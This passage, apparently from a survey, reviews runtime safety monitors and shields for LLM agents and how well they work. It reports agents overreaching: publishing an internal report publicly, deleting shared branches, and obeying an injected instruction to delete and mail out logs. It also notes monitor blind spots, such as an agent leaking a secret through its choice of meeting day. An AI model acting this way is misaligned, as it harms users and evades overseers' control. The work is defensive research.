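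They propose that logs record twelve fields for every event, including the time, any approval, the source of the data, and the state before and after the event. Without these fields, even a transcript of every word the agent read and wrote may not be enough to determine whether the agent broke a rule.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some rules cannot be checked from a single trace, even with perfect logs. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file about whether a merger will go ahead and then has to propose a meeting day to a supplier. Agent A always proposes Tuesday. Agent B proposes Tuesday if the merger is going ahead and Wednesday if it isn't.

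If the merger is going ahead, both agents read the file and send "Tuesday", so they leave the same trace. Agent B's message discloses the merger to anyone who knows its habit, while Agent A's discloses nothing. A monitor that receives only the trace has to give both agents the same verdict. The model's written reasoning might reveal the habit, but the model doesn't have to write it down.

Secrecy in the strict sense requires that outsiders would receive the same messages, with the same probabilities, whatever the file contained. This is a condition on a set of possible runs, called a *hyperproperty*. No single run can violate it, so it has no bad prefixes for an automaton to detect.

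An engineer can test for a leak by running the agent many times in a copy of its environment with different versions of the file. If the file had only two possible contents, this would quickly expose Agent B. A real document has too many possible contents to try them all, and a leak that only slightly changes the probability of a message takes many runs to distinguish from chance.

The two-state email rule guarantees strict secrecy without any such comparison. The agent can send messages outside only before it reads the file, so the file's contents cannot affect them. This holds only if the gate covers every route out of the company and the agent carries nothing it has read into a later run, because the automaton resets at the start of each run. The rule also stops Agent A from sending its harmless "Tuesday".

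## A short list of true-or-false facts as the state

To enforce the email rule, a program only has to remember whether the agent has read a confidential file. That fact does not predict what the agent will do next. An engineer who also wants predictions can track several facts and use logs to estimate how they change from step to step. Computer scientists call this *predicate abstraction*. If it works, the resulting state is short enough to list but still has enough detail to be Markov.

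### From transcripts to probabilities

The method has four steps:

1. Choose the facts. In the backup example, these could be "the original exists" and "a copy exists".
2. Map each transcript to truth values. A program reads the transcript up to some step and returns, for instance, (true, false), meaning that the original exists but no copy does. Two facts give four possible states, and k facts give 2ᵏ.
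3. Count transitions. The program goes through the logs and counts how often each state follows each other state.
4. Compute the chance of reaching an unsafe state. Here the unsafe state is (false, false), which means that the file is lost.

Suppose the logs contain 100 steps that start from (true, false). In 80 of them the agent makes a copy, in 10 nothing changes, and in 10 the agent deletes the original and loses the file. Suppose also that the agent never loses a file that has a copy. If x is the chance of eventually losing the file from (true, false), then

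x = 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × x + 0.1 × 1,

so x is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 11%.

The x on the right-hand side depends on the Markov property. Under that property, an agent that has just failed to make a copy has the same prospects as one that has not tried yet, which is false if the disk is full. The counts also reflect both the environment's behaviour and the agent's choices. A more cautious agent would be less likely to delete too early, so the 11% would not apply to it even with the same disk and backup tool.

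Wang and Sun (2025) built a safety monitor, *Pro²Guard* (later renamed ProbGuard), on this method. In one example, a household robot must not run a microwave with a fork inside. The two facts are whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. The chance that both will become true, estimated from the logs, is 4% at the start and 34% once the fork is inside. With a limit of 5%, the monitor intervenes as soon as the robot puts the fork in, while the microwave is still off.

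The monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. The warning contains the rule, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely.

Some possible transitions never appear in the logs, so ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every transition that the engineer has declared possible. If a state has three possible next states and the agent never moved to the unsafe one in 30 transitions, the estimated chance of that move is 1/33, or about 3%, instead of zero. For rules with deadlines, such as driving off within ten seconds of a green light when the road is clear, Wang and Sun add a countdown to the state, much like the counter for the water valve.

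They tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 runs of each task to estimate its transition probabilities:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop when the predicted risk exceeds 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop when the predicted risk exceeds 10% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn when the predicted risk exceeds 10% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

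Stopping the agent even at a low predicted risk prevented nearly all the harm but also most of the work. Warnings prevented about two thirds of the harm and preserved four fifths of the completed tasks.

Wang and Sun also applied the monitor to Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. In all seven scenarios, the monitor raised an alarm before the car broke a traffic law or crashed, in one case 38.66 seconds before. That was with the alarm set to trigger when the predicted risk exceeded 30%, which also flagged every safe run. With a 70% threshold, there were no false alarms, but the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead.

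Thirty runs are too few for a formal guarantee. Wang and Sun calculate that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence on the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. That guarantee would cover only the error from having too few runs. Wang and Sun acknowledge that if the chosen facts omit something that matters, such as a delayed effect, the predicted risk can be wrong however many runs the engineer collects. Learning separate probabilities for each task also suits a robot that repeats its chores better than an assistant whose users keep asking for new things.

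### Facts that a program has to guess

Dantas and colleagues give three typical facts for an agent's state: whether the user is authenticated, whether the agent has exceeded its budget, and whether it has exposed personal data. A program can look up the first two, but the third requires a fallible judge, as Ray's rule on personal data did. If a detector misses personal data in one message, the state can stay wrong for the rest of the run, and every later prediction starts from that wrong state.

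One remedy is to store a probability for each fact instead of a truth value. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) use such probabilities to calculate an upper bound on the chance that an action breaks a policy. The bound holds regardless of how the errors in the individual facts are correlated.

Suppose a rule forbids emailing personal data to outsiders. One detector gives a probability of 0.2 that a message contains personal data, and another gives 0.1 that the recipient is an outsider. If the two facts are independent, the chance of a violation is 0.02. But personal data may be especially common in messages to outsiders, and the chance could then be as high as 0.1. A gate with a limit of 0.05 would allow the email at 0.02 and block it at 0.1. Wrongly assuming independence also caused the error with the cached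 backup check.

### A guarantee for any model behind the shield

ProbGuard's probabilities depend on how the agent behaves, so the engineer has to estimate them again whenever the language model changes. Baheri and Wei (2026) avoid this in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* by counting transitions separately for each action. The resulting table describes how the environment responds to a call, and the calculation assumes that the agent always takes the worst permitted action.

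They call their central requirement *abstract Markovness*. If h is the transcript so far, φ(h) the list of truth values that a program reads from it, and a the next action, then

Pr(next facts | h, a) = Pr(next facts | φ(h), a).

This is the Markov property applied to the list of facts. The model may still read the whole transcript when it chooses the action. Baheri and Wei also assume that harm is permanent, that the agent can always halt safely and hand over to a person, and that the environment responds the same way whichever model makes the call.

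Let Vₖ(s) be the highest chance of harm within k more steps from state s. V₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For every other state, except the one reached by halting, where the risk stays at 0,

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a of Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′).

Heck and colleagues used the lowest achievable risk in their shields, because they assumed the agent would choose well afterwards. Baheri and Wei use the highest achievable risk, so the result holds for any model that the shield restricts to permitted actions.

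For example, suppose each message has a 1% chance of going to the wrong person, which counts as harm. The worst choice is to send a message at every step, so Vₖ = 0.01 + 0.99 × Vₖ₋₁. This gives 1% after one step, 4.9% after five and 9.6% after ten. A shield with a 5% limit could permit sending in a five-step task but not in a ten-step one, even if most agents would send only one message.

The transition probabilities are unknown, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs and add a margin for error. For a call with two possible outcomes and 4,000 observations, their formula adds 3.2 percentage points to the observed probability of the worse outcome. This margin gives 95% confidence that the bounds hold for all 100 such combinations of state and action. If a combination has too few observations, the calculation assumes the call's worst possible outcome.

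An engineer therefore has to list every possible outcome of each call in each state. Including outcomes that can't happen only loosens the bound, but omitting one that can happen invalidates the guarantee.

If the bound exceeds the limit, a program removes permitted actions one at a time until the bound is low enough. It prioritizes removing high-risk actions that the task rarely needs, and tries to leave a way to reach the goal.

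Baheri and Wei checked the calculation on a grid of 49 squares, nine of them unsafe, where they knew the true probabilities. From 12,000 logged episodes, the method produced a shield with a certified risk of at most 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated this with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified bound every time. However, the shield forbade half of all combinations of position and move.

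### Hazards that never appear in the logs

The file-system sandbox is closer to an agent's real work. Its four facts cover the agent's location, write access, confirmation and past destructive calls. The agent has to obtain confirmation and then make an authorised change to live production files. Each attempt to read has a 50% chance of obtaining confirmation. The agent can cause harm by changing permissions in production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message.

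Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either. They used these logs to build five shields and then let an adversarial agent look for harm within each:

| Shield | Combinations of state and action forbidden | Runs in which the adversary caused harm |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0% | 100% |
| Certifies only the agent in the logs | 0% | 100% |
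| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | 80.2% | 0% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates of the probabilities | 8.3% | 0% |
| Baheri and Wei's worst-case method | 4.2% | 0% |

The first two shields certified a risk of zero because no harm had occurred in the logs. Baheri and Wei's shield blocked the same hazards without any examples of them, because it assigns the worst possible outcome to any action with too little data. It forbade only about four of the 96 combinations. The scripted agent completed the task in 99% of episodes under all five shields.

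Next, they tested seven controllers with the same shield, without rebuilding it: the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two temperatures. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the controllers' rates of harm ranged from 0% to 84.7% of episodes. With it, none caused harm in a total of 1,050 episodes. At 95% confidence, each controller's rate of harm with the shield is below 2%, and the average across controllers is below 0.29%.

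Without the shield, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield prevented all of this harm by blocking 39 deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. For one of the 3-billion-parameter controllers, the shield raised the success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%. That model tended to change permissions too early, but it went back to obtain confirmation when the shield blocked the call and prompted it again. The smallest model at zero temperature never completed the task, with or without the shield.

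This is good evidence that one shield can work for several models without predicting what they will do. It is weaker evidence about attacks in general, because the sandbox contains only harms that its four facts can express. Reading a confidential file and mailing it out, without deleting anything, would not have counted as harm in the sandbox, so the shield would have had no basis for blocking it. The guarantee also holds only while the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same, so an engineer who gives the agent a new tool has to extend the table.

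### Testing whether the facts are enough

Baheri and Wei use the logs to test abstract Markovness. For each combination of state and action with enough data, they check whether what happened next still depended on the previous state.

The test found no such dependence in any of the 15 combinations it could check in the sandbox or the 160 it could check on the grid. Baheri and Wei then deleted the confirmation fact from the sandbox's state, and 4 of 7 combinations failed the test. Without that fact, an agent with confirmation and one without it can be in the same state, and the previous state helps distinguish them.

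A failed test is evidence that the facts are insufficient, and an engineer can respond by adding another, but passing the test does not establish that they are sufficient.

The test covers only combinations that occur often in the logs. In the sandbox, 15 of the 96 combinations had enough data, and the competent agent had never taken the steps that lead to harm. The shield's guarantee depends on the Markov assumption for all permitted actions, including those the test could not check.

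The test also looks back only one step. Suppose an email to a supplier leads to a changed order ten steps later, and no fact in the state records the email. Just before the order changes, the current and previous states can be the same whether or not the email was sent, so comparing previous states won't reveal the email's effect.

Testing more of the history requires much more data. When Baheri and Wei included the previous action as well as the previous state, no combination on the grid had enough data to test. In the sandbox without the confirmation fact, the largest estimated dependence rose from 0.18 to 0.63, but the number of failed combinations fell from four to two.

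*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows how a test can miss a violation of the Markov property. It reports two tests on 15 sets of artificial runs in which the next step depended on the previous two states. The first test compared how long successful runs took with the times a Markov model predicted, and it accepted all 15 sets as Markov. The second checked whether adding the earlier state improved the forecast, and it rejected all 15. The paper leaves testing on raw logs from standard agent benchmarks to future work, so these results do not settle whether real agents pass.

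Even a correct rejection does not show which fact is missing. When a detailed model of the system exists, verification researchers can find the missing fact systematically using *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. A program looks for a route to harm in the simplified model and checks whether that route is possible in the detailed one. If it is not, the program splits a state in the simplified model to remove the route.

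Suppose a simplified model contains only the fact "the original exists". In this model, backing up the file and then deleting the original appears to risk losing the file. The detailed model includes the copy, so the program finds that these steps are harmless and adds the fact "a copy exists" to the simplified model. *Counterexample-guided Planning* (2012) applies the method to planning and adds facts only in the states where the objective requires them. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extends the method to MDPs. An office assistant usually has no detailed model to check against, so the engineer has to work out from failures and experience which fact is missing.

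An engineer who adds a fact in response to a failed test should build the guarantee from new logs, because Baheri and Wei's proof does not cover facts chosen using the same data used to certify the shield.

### What the missing history can cost

Facts that are only approximately Markov may still be useful. Let η be the largest difference that history can make to the next step once the facts and the action are fixed. To measure it, take two histories with the same facts, add up the absolute differences between their probabilities for every next state, and choose the pair of histories with the largest total. Baheri and Wei prove that over n steps, ignoring this history adds at most

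½ × n × η

to the certified risk. The half appears because the sum counts every shift in probability twice, once where the probability falls and once where it rises. If one history gives a 10% chance of failure and another gives 14%, the sum is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, but the risk has risen by only 0.04. A difference of this kind can occur at each of the n steps.

To add at most 0.05 to the risk, η can be at most 0.01 in a ten-step task and at most 0.0001 in a 1,000-step task. The requirement therefore gets much harder to meet as agents take on longer tasks.

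Baheri and Wei estimated η at 0.08 for the sandbox. Over the sandbox's ten steps, this would add 0.40 to the certified risk, far above the 5% limit that the shield was meant to enforce. But the estimate may be due to chance. When Baheri and Wei randomly shuffled the previous states to remove any real dependence, the 95th percentile of the estimates was still 0.20. The true value could therefore be zero, but the logs are not enough to show that it is below 0.01.

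More precise estimates would require much more data. Under the inequality that Baheri and Wei use for their error margins, guaranteeing an estimate within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 74,000 observations of one call with two outcomes. An estimate within 0.0001 takes about 740 million. Comparing two histories requires such an estimate for each, and η covers every pair of histories that could occur.

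The formula gives the worst case, and the actual error can be much smaller. In the full-disk example, backing up an unprotected file has a 90% chance of success at first and no chance after a failure, so η is at least 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. Over the three steps of backing up twice and then deleting, the formula gives an error bound of 2.7, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The actual error was 0.09, the difference between the predicted 0.01 chance of loss and the true chance of 0.1. An engineer who understands the environment can therefore sometimes justify a much tighter bound, but adding the missing fact is better because it removes the error completely.

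### Do useful states depend on the goal?

The sandbox's facts work because its designers knew which task the agent would perform and which harms were possible. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, argue that no fixed list of facts can serve an agent with open-ended goals:

1. A state in an MDP is a summary of the history that preserves the Markov property.
2. One summary can serve every goal only if it makes all the distinctions that any of those goals requires.
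3. In language environments such as web browsers and command lines, different goals require different distinctions.
4. A summary that serves every goal therefore has to keep almost everything, so it collapses towards the full history. Anything shorter serves only some goals.
5. Without a fixed set of states, there is no transition function to estimate, however much data an engineer collects.

The third premise is plausible. On a shopping site, whether the cart contains one item or two matters to an agent that pays for the cart, but not to one that summarises reviews. The paying agent can ignore the wording of the reviews.

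The argument is weaker in the step from "useful for every goal" to "Markov". An environment's response to an action does not usually depend on the agent's goal. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) uses puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. The positions of the player and the boxes determine the result of every push, whether the goal is to store the boxes or block the door. A description of these positions is also much shorter than the history, since many sequences of moves lead to the same positions.

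The contents of a sealed computer's disk and memory can likewise form a Markov state for every goal, even though different histories can produce the same contents. The fourth step is therefore false for closed environments. Jeong and colleagues consider using a very detailed hidden state, as in a POMDP, but reply that this presupposes the states and transition function whose existence is in question. Their reply is somewhat persuasive for the open web, where nobody can read or even list the underlying state. But it supports only the conclusion that engineers often cannot write down a state that works for every goal, not that no such state exists.

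Safety may also require fewer distinctions than success. The rule "never delete an unprotected file" depends on whether a copy exists, both for an agent freeing disk space and for one reorganising a photo collection. The automata that track rules over traces likewise keep only the distinctions each rule needs. The sandbox's facts omit file contents, so they would be useless for writing a summary, but they are enough to enforce its two safety rules.

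This reply works best when the safety rules are few and fixed. Each new fact can double the number of states, so 5 facts give up to 32 states and 20 give up to about a million. Some rules do depend on the goal, because a user's request can make an otherwise forbidden deletion legitimate. The sandbox represents this with its confirmation fact.

Predicting harm also depends on the agent's goal if the forecast includes the agent's own behaviour. A robot told to heat food is more likely to switch on the microwave than one told to clean it, which is a good reason for ProbGuard to learn separate probabilities for each task. Baheri and Wei avoid this dependence by assuming the agent makes the worst permitted choice at every step, but their shield may then forbid actions that an agent with a harmless goal would have used safely.

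### Letting the agent choose the facts

Jeong and colleagues propose that the agent create its own states as it works. It first writes a plan as a series of statements that should become true, such as "the inventory contains a metal pot" and "the water is boiling". It then takes an action to make the next statement true, and a separate check compares the result with that statement. If the check succeeds, the statement becomes a *certified state*. If not, the agent tries another action, and after too many failures it rewrites the rest of the plan.

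Jeong and colleagues prove that the certified states are Markov when combined with the remaining plan. The proof assumes that the environment's response depends on earlier history only through the current certified state and the remaining plan. They call this assumption mild, but it is close to what they set out to prove.

The full disk is a counterexample. Suppose the certified state is "the original exists" and the next statement in the plan is "a copy exists". The agent tries to back up the file and fails. Failed attempts don't change the certified state or the plan, so both are the same as before, even though the next backup is now certain to fail.

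The proof also requires the agent to choose each action based only on the current state and the next statement. In the implementation, the agent also receives a record of its failed attempts so that it does not repeat them. Two agents with the same certified state and plan can therefore behave differently if their past failures differ. The record would have to be part of the state for the proof to apply.

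The method does improve task performance. Jeong and colleagues compared it with other methods that require no additional training, on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark and measure | Best earlier result listed | Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner, plans meeting all requirements | 44.4% | 65.6% |
| AssistantBench, accuracy | 28.3% | 31.8% |
| ScienceWorld, average score | 47.9 | 59.2 |
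| HotpotQA, exact answers | 54.2% | 58.3% |
| MuSiQue, exact answers | 34.2% | 41.4% |

These comparisons do not isolate the benefit of explicit states. In some cases the methods used different language models, and in TravelPlanner the agent chose only after the program had removed options that would break the benchmark's rules.

For safety, the reliability of the check matters more than the scores. Whether the program certified the goal matched whether the final answer was correct in 79% of runs on HotpotQA and 60% on MuSiQue. On AssistantBench, after two failed checks in a row, the program accepts a finding if it has any substantive content. That is reasonable when a partial answer earns partial credit, but a shield could not rely on the fact "a copy exists" if the program might certify it after two failed checks.

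The agent also chooses statements that mark progress towards its goal. An agent told to free disk space might certify that the disk has enough room without checking whether the files it deleted had copies.

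## Why lists of unsafe states transfer poorly

An agent that chooses which facts to track will mostly track its own progress, so someone else has to specify which outcomes are unacceptable. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually do this by listing unsafe states. In a typical textbook problem, a robot crosses a grid, and the engineer lists the squares it must never enter, such as (2, 3) and (4, 1).

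A list of forbidden squares works for a robot on a grid because the engineer knows every square before the robot moves. The robot's coordinates show whether it is on a forbidden square, without any need for interpretation. The same squares are forbidden whatever the robot is fetching and whoever sent it. Because the robot moves one square at a time, it can still turn away when it is next to a forbidden square. An agent that handles email, code or payments may have none of these advantages.

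### Listing outcomes in advance

A list of unsafe states goes out of date whenever the agent gets a new tool. An engineer can easily list some bad outcomes for an office agent, such as an empty customer table, a password in a public code repository or a payment to a fraudster, but some harms arise only from combinations of actions. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AUTOSPEC* that reading credentials and calling an outside service are both routine, but doing one after the other may leak the credentials.

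Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident in which the company's coding agent, Claude, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A list of specific unsafe outcomes would probably not have included this one. An automated check stopped the attempt because its rules cover broad categories, such as sending internal data outside the company. Categories can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but a person or system then has to decide whether a particular outcome belongs to the category.

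### Recognising an unsafe state

A program can sometimes look up the fact that determines whether an action is safe. The same code upload is routine if it goes to a team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one, so Anthropic's check looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs.

Other cases depend on what a text means and what is true in the world. The sentence "The Leeds office will close in March" is confidential until the company announces the closure and harmless afterwards. A payment to a supplier's new bank account is correct if the supplier has changed banks, but loses money if a fraudster sent the notice of the change. A second language model can classify such cases, but its errors accumulate over a run, as Ray's work on gates showed.

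Writing the rule in formal notation doesn't remove the need for judgement. Dantas and colleagues report that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. That result comes from a single benchmark, and they give most of their survey's main findings the lowest certainty rating.

Mistakes in the list of bad states also cause mistakes about which actions are safe. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues work backwards from the bad states to find the actions that lead to them. If the list omits a harmful outcome, every route to it looks safe.

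### What the user authorised

Suppose an agent deletes a folder called "2024 drafts" for each of two users. The first user asked it to delete the folder. The second asked it to tidy the desktop and still needed the drafts. Both disks end up with the same contents, so a list of forbidden disk states either forbids the result the first user requested or permits the second user's loss.

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue that whether deleting an email is appropriate depends on the message, on whether the account is for work or personal use, and on whether the goal is to clear out trash or erase sensitive messages. An engineer who writes fixed rules has to anticipate all these purposes during development, a problem that *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) also describes.

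*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines security as a relation between an action and its context. An action is secure if the instruction comes from a trusted source, the overall objective is approved, the action serves the current task, and information stays within permission boundaries. The framework relies on "oracle functions" to determine whether these conditions hold, so the definition does not explain how to check them.

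The extended state is easy to write down. With ten folders, an engineer can record for each one whether the agent deleted it and whether the user authorised that. This gives 4¹⁰ states, or about a million, of which 3¹⁰ (59,049) are safe, since only one of the four combinations for each folder, deletion without authorisation, is harmful. Nobody has to list the safe states, because they are simply the ones in which every deleted folder was authorised. The hard part is working out which folders a request like "tidy up" authorises the agent to delete.

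Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the person who would otherwise approve each risky action. The classifier is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It treats what the user requested as authorised and whatever the agent decides on its own as unauthorised.

One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

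Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees. It missed 17% of the overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that someone noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change history on the server. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, the classifier missed only 5.7%. The two test sets differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the difference in miss rates is consistent with consent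 being harder to judge than danger.

The classifier's errors also depend on which text it reads. A version that read only the tool calls missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly requested. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own messages because they could bias the classifier toward approval, and tool replies because they may contain an attacker's instructions. So if the user never named a job, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up.

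Delegation can also make an unauthorised task look authorised. When one agent gives a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's transcript. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the classifier can still compare the task with the user's original request.

OpenAI treats authorisation similarly in its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, a reviewing agent can approve even a high-risk action if the user has given sufficient authorisation. Vaughan (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, cites an OpenAI figure that the reviewer catches 90.3% of overreaching actions. OpenAI and Anthropic used different tests, so their miss rates do not show which system is better.

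Another approach is to predict the necessary permissions from the task before the agent starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a classifier trained for this purpose withheld at least one required permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Claude Haiku given a few examples. The trained classifier also granted some permissions the tasks did not need.

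A program can easily check whether a user clicked "approve", but approval doesn't reliably show that an action is safe. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through ordinary requests and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

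The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its product works. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment tested whether people notice danger, not whether the classifier understands what they want. The experiment still suggests that a click is weak evidence of consent.

A list of unsafe states can represent how severe a harm is, but not whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic scored the two separately when it reviewed real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, on a second scale, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7 for harm. Harmful actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged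 sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

### Points of no return

A correct list can still trigger too late if harm becomes almost certain several steps before the agent reaches a listed state. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) measured how often this happens in different kinds of task.

Their state has three parts: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far (five levels), the most powerful type of tool it has used so far (four levels), and how reversible its actions are (three levels). Twelve rules sort the resulting 60 states into "safe", "mild", "elevated", "critical" and "violated". For example, reading sensitive data makes the state at least "mild", and then taking an irreversible network action, such as sending an email, makes it "violated". The first two parts can never fall, because they record the highest level reached so far.

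Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, ten in each of four categories, and collected 357 runs. For each category, they estimated how often the agent moved between risk levels and calculated the chance of a violation within five steps. They called a level a *point of no return* if this chance exceeded 85%:

| Type of task | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
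|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85.1% from "mild", 96.9% from "elevated" |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Under 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 2 of 67 | Under 5% from any level |

If the risk were the same at every step, 85.1% over five steps would be about 32% per step. An engineer might reasonably list "mild" as an unsafe state for communication tasks, but listing it for system administration would mostly produce false alarms.

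The term "point of no return" overstates the finding, because the percentages describe what an agent is likely to do if nobody intervenes. A gate can still block an email at the last step.

The labels may also exaggerate the danger. Dhodapkar and Pishori's program checks whether the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email contained. An agent that reads customer records and sends a properly anonymised summary therefore counts as a violator. They acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks, which often require sending something.

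They then built a monitor that raises an alarm when the predicted risk is too high. On 72 test runs, it caught 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

The type of task could explain almost all of the monitor's success. Flagging every communication and data-handling run from the start, without tracking any state, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full data (96.8%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). Dhodapkar and Pishori's comparison leaves out this rule, so their results do not show that tracking the risk level helps.

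In another of their tests, removing data sensitivity from the state raised the accuracy of next-state predictions from 74.0% to 80.9%, perhaps partly because a state with fewer distinctions is easier to predict. Dhodapkar and Pishori still kept data sensitivity in the state because the monitor needs it to recognise a leak. Without it, an email sent after reading credentials looks the same as one sent after reading a public web page.

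### Revising the rules from labelled runs

Ma and colleagues built AutoSpec to keep rules up to date as agents and tools change. It starts with an expert's rules, a set of runs that people labelled safe or unsafe, and a library of facts that a program can check, such as "this command deletes files". It finds the runs the rules misclassify, searches for facts that separate missed violations from false alarms, and keeps the revision that most improves the results.

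In one example, a rule flags every network call, including those of nine harmless scripts that install software. AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. It then finds a script that steals credentials, which the rule missed because it does not recognise the script's route as a network call. AutoSpec adds a second condition that flags reading credentials together with contacting an outside host.

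Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 runs of agents executing code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. The expert rules raised 31 false alarms and missed one unsafe run for code, but for robots they raised no false alarms and missed 35 of the 52 unsafe runs. After revision, the rules raised two false alarms and missed no unsafe runs for code, and raised four false alarms and missed three unsafe runs for robots. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe runs caught, rose from 0.698 to 0.980 for code and from 0.493 to 0.933 for robots.

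The paper describes a separate test set, but the robot figures cannot come from it because they cover all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset. Another experiment gives better evidence of transfer. AutoSpec learned rules from 70% of the tasks, and Ma and colleagues tested them on the rest. On those new tasks, the rules scored 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The robot rules missed 11% of the unsafe runs, and 20% of their alarms were false.

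AutoSpec can combine only the facts in its library, which has 16 to 24 for each domain. If two runs match on all of these facts but the user authorised the deletion in only one of them, no combination can classify both correctly. Ma and colleagues note that such unresolved errors indicate a missing fact, but an engineer still has to add it.

AutoSpec also depends on its labels. People labelled the runs by hand for these tests, but Ma and colleagues suggest using the approvals and rejections that users already give in deployment. If users approved dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, AutoSpec would learn to permit those commands.

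### Adding accumulated risk to the state

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a running total of risk instead of a list of forbidden situations. Its state consists of the user's request, everything the system has observed so far, and the accumulated *safety cost*, a score that rises with each risky step. The observations amount to the full history, but the accumulated cost makes a simple rule possible because each run has a fixed budget of 20.

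Before allowing an action, the system generates 200 possible outputs, scores each one, and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and tries another. After several failures, it ends the run with a safe reply.

Focusing on the worst outcomes matters when serious harm is rare. Suppose an action causes no harm 98% of the time and 100 units of harm otherwise. Its average harm is 2, which is well within the limit, but the average over the worst 5% of outcomes is 40, so the system rejects it.

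The running total matters when many small risks add up. If each step adds 6 to the total, three steps fit within the budget but a fourth exceeds it, even if all four are identical. Heck and colleagues' example also required a record of earlier risk, because the same action was acceptable only if the agent had taken little risk beforehand.

Pan and colleagues tested the method with four language models on Agent Security Bench. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 76.9% to 45.2% when the malicious instructions were in the prompt, and from 48.6% to 29.7% when they were in tool replies. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Removing the shared budget raised the success rate of prompt attacks to an average of 85.5%, a larger effect than removing any other component. The method is a substantial improvement, but nearly half of the prompt attacks still succeeded, and computation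 took 2.34 times as long.

The budget is useful only if the scores are accurate. Part of each score comes from keywords. A tool named "send_email" matches two danger words, "send" and "email", which puts it in the highest risk class. Its keyword score is therefore at least 12 × 1.8 = 21.6, more than the whole budget, even for a harmless message to a colleague. A language model's assessment then adjusts the score, but the keyword part is the same whether the request came from the user or an attacker.

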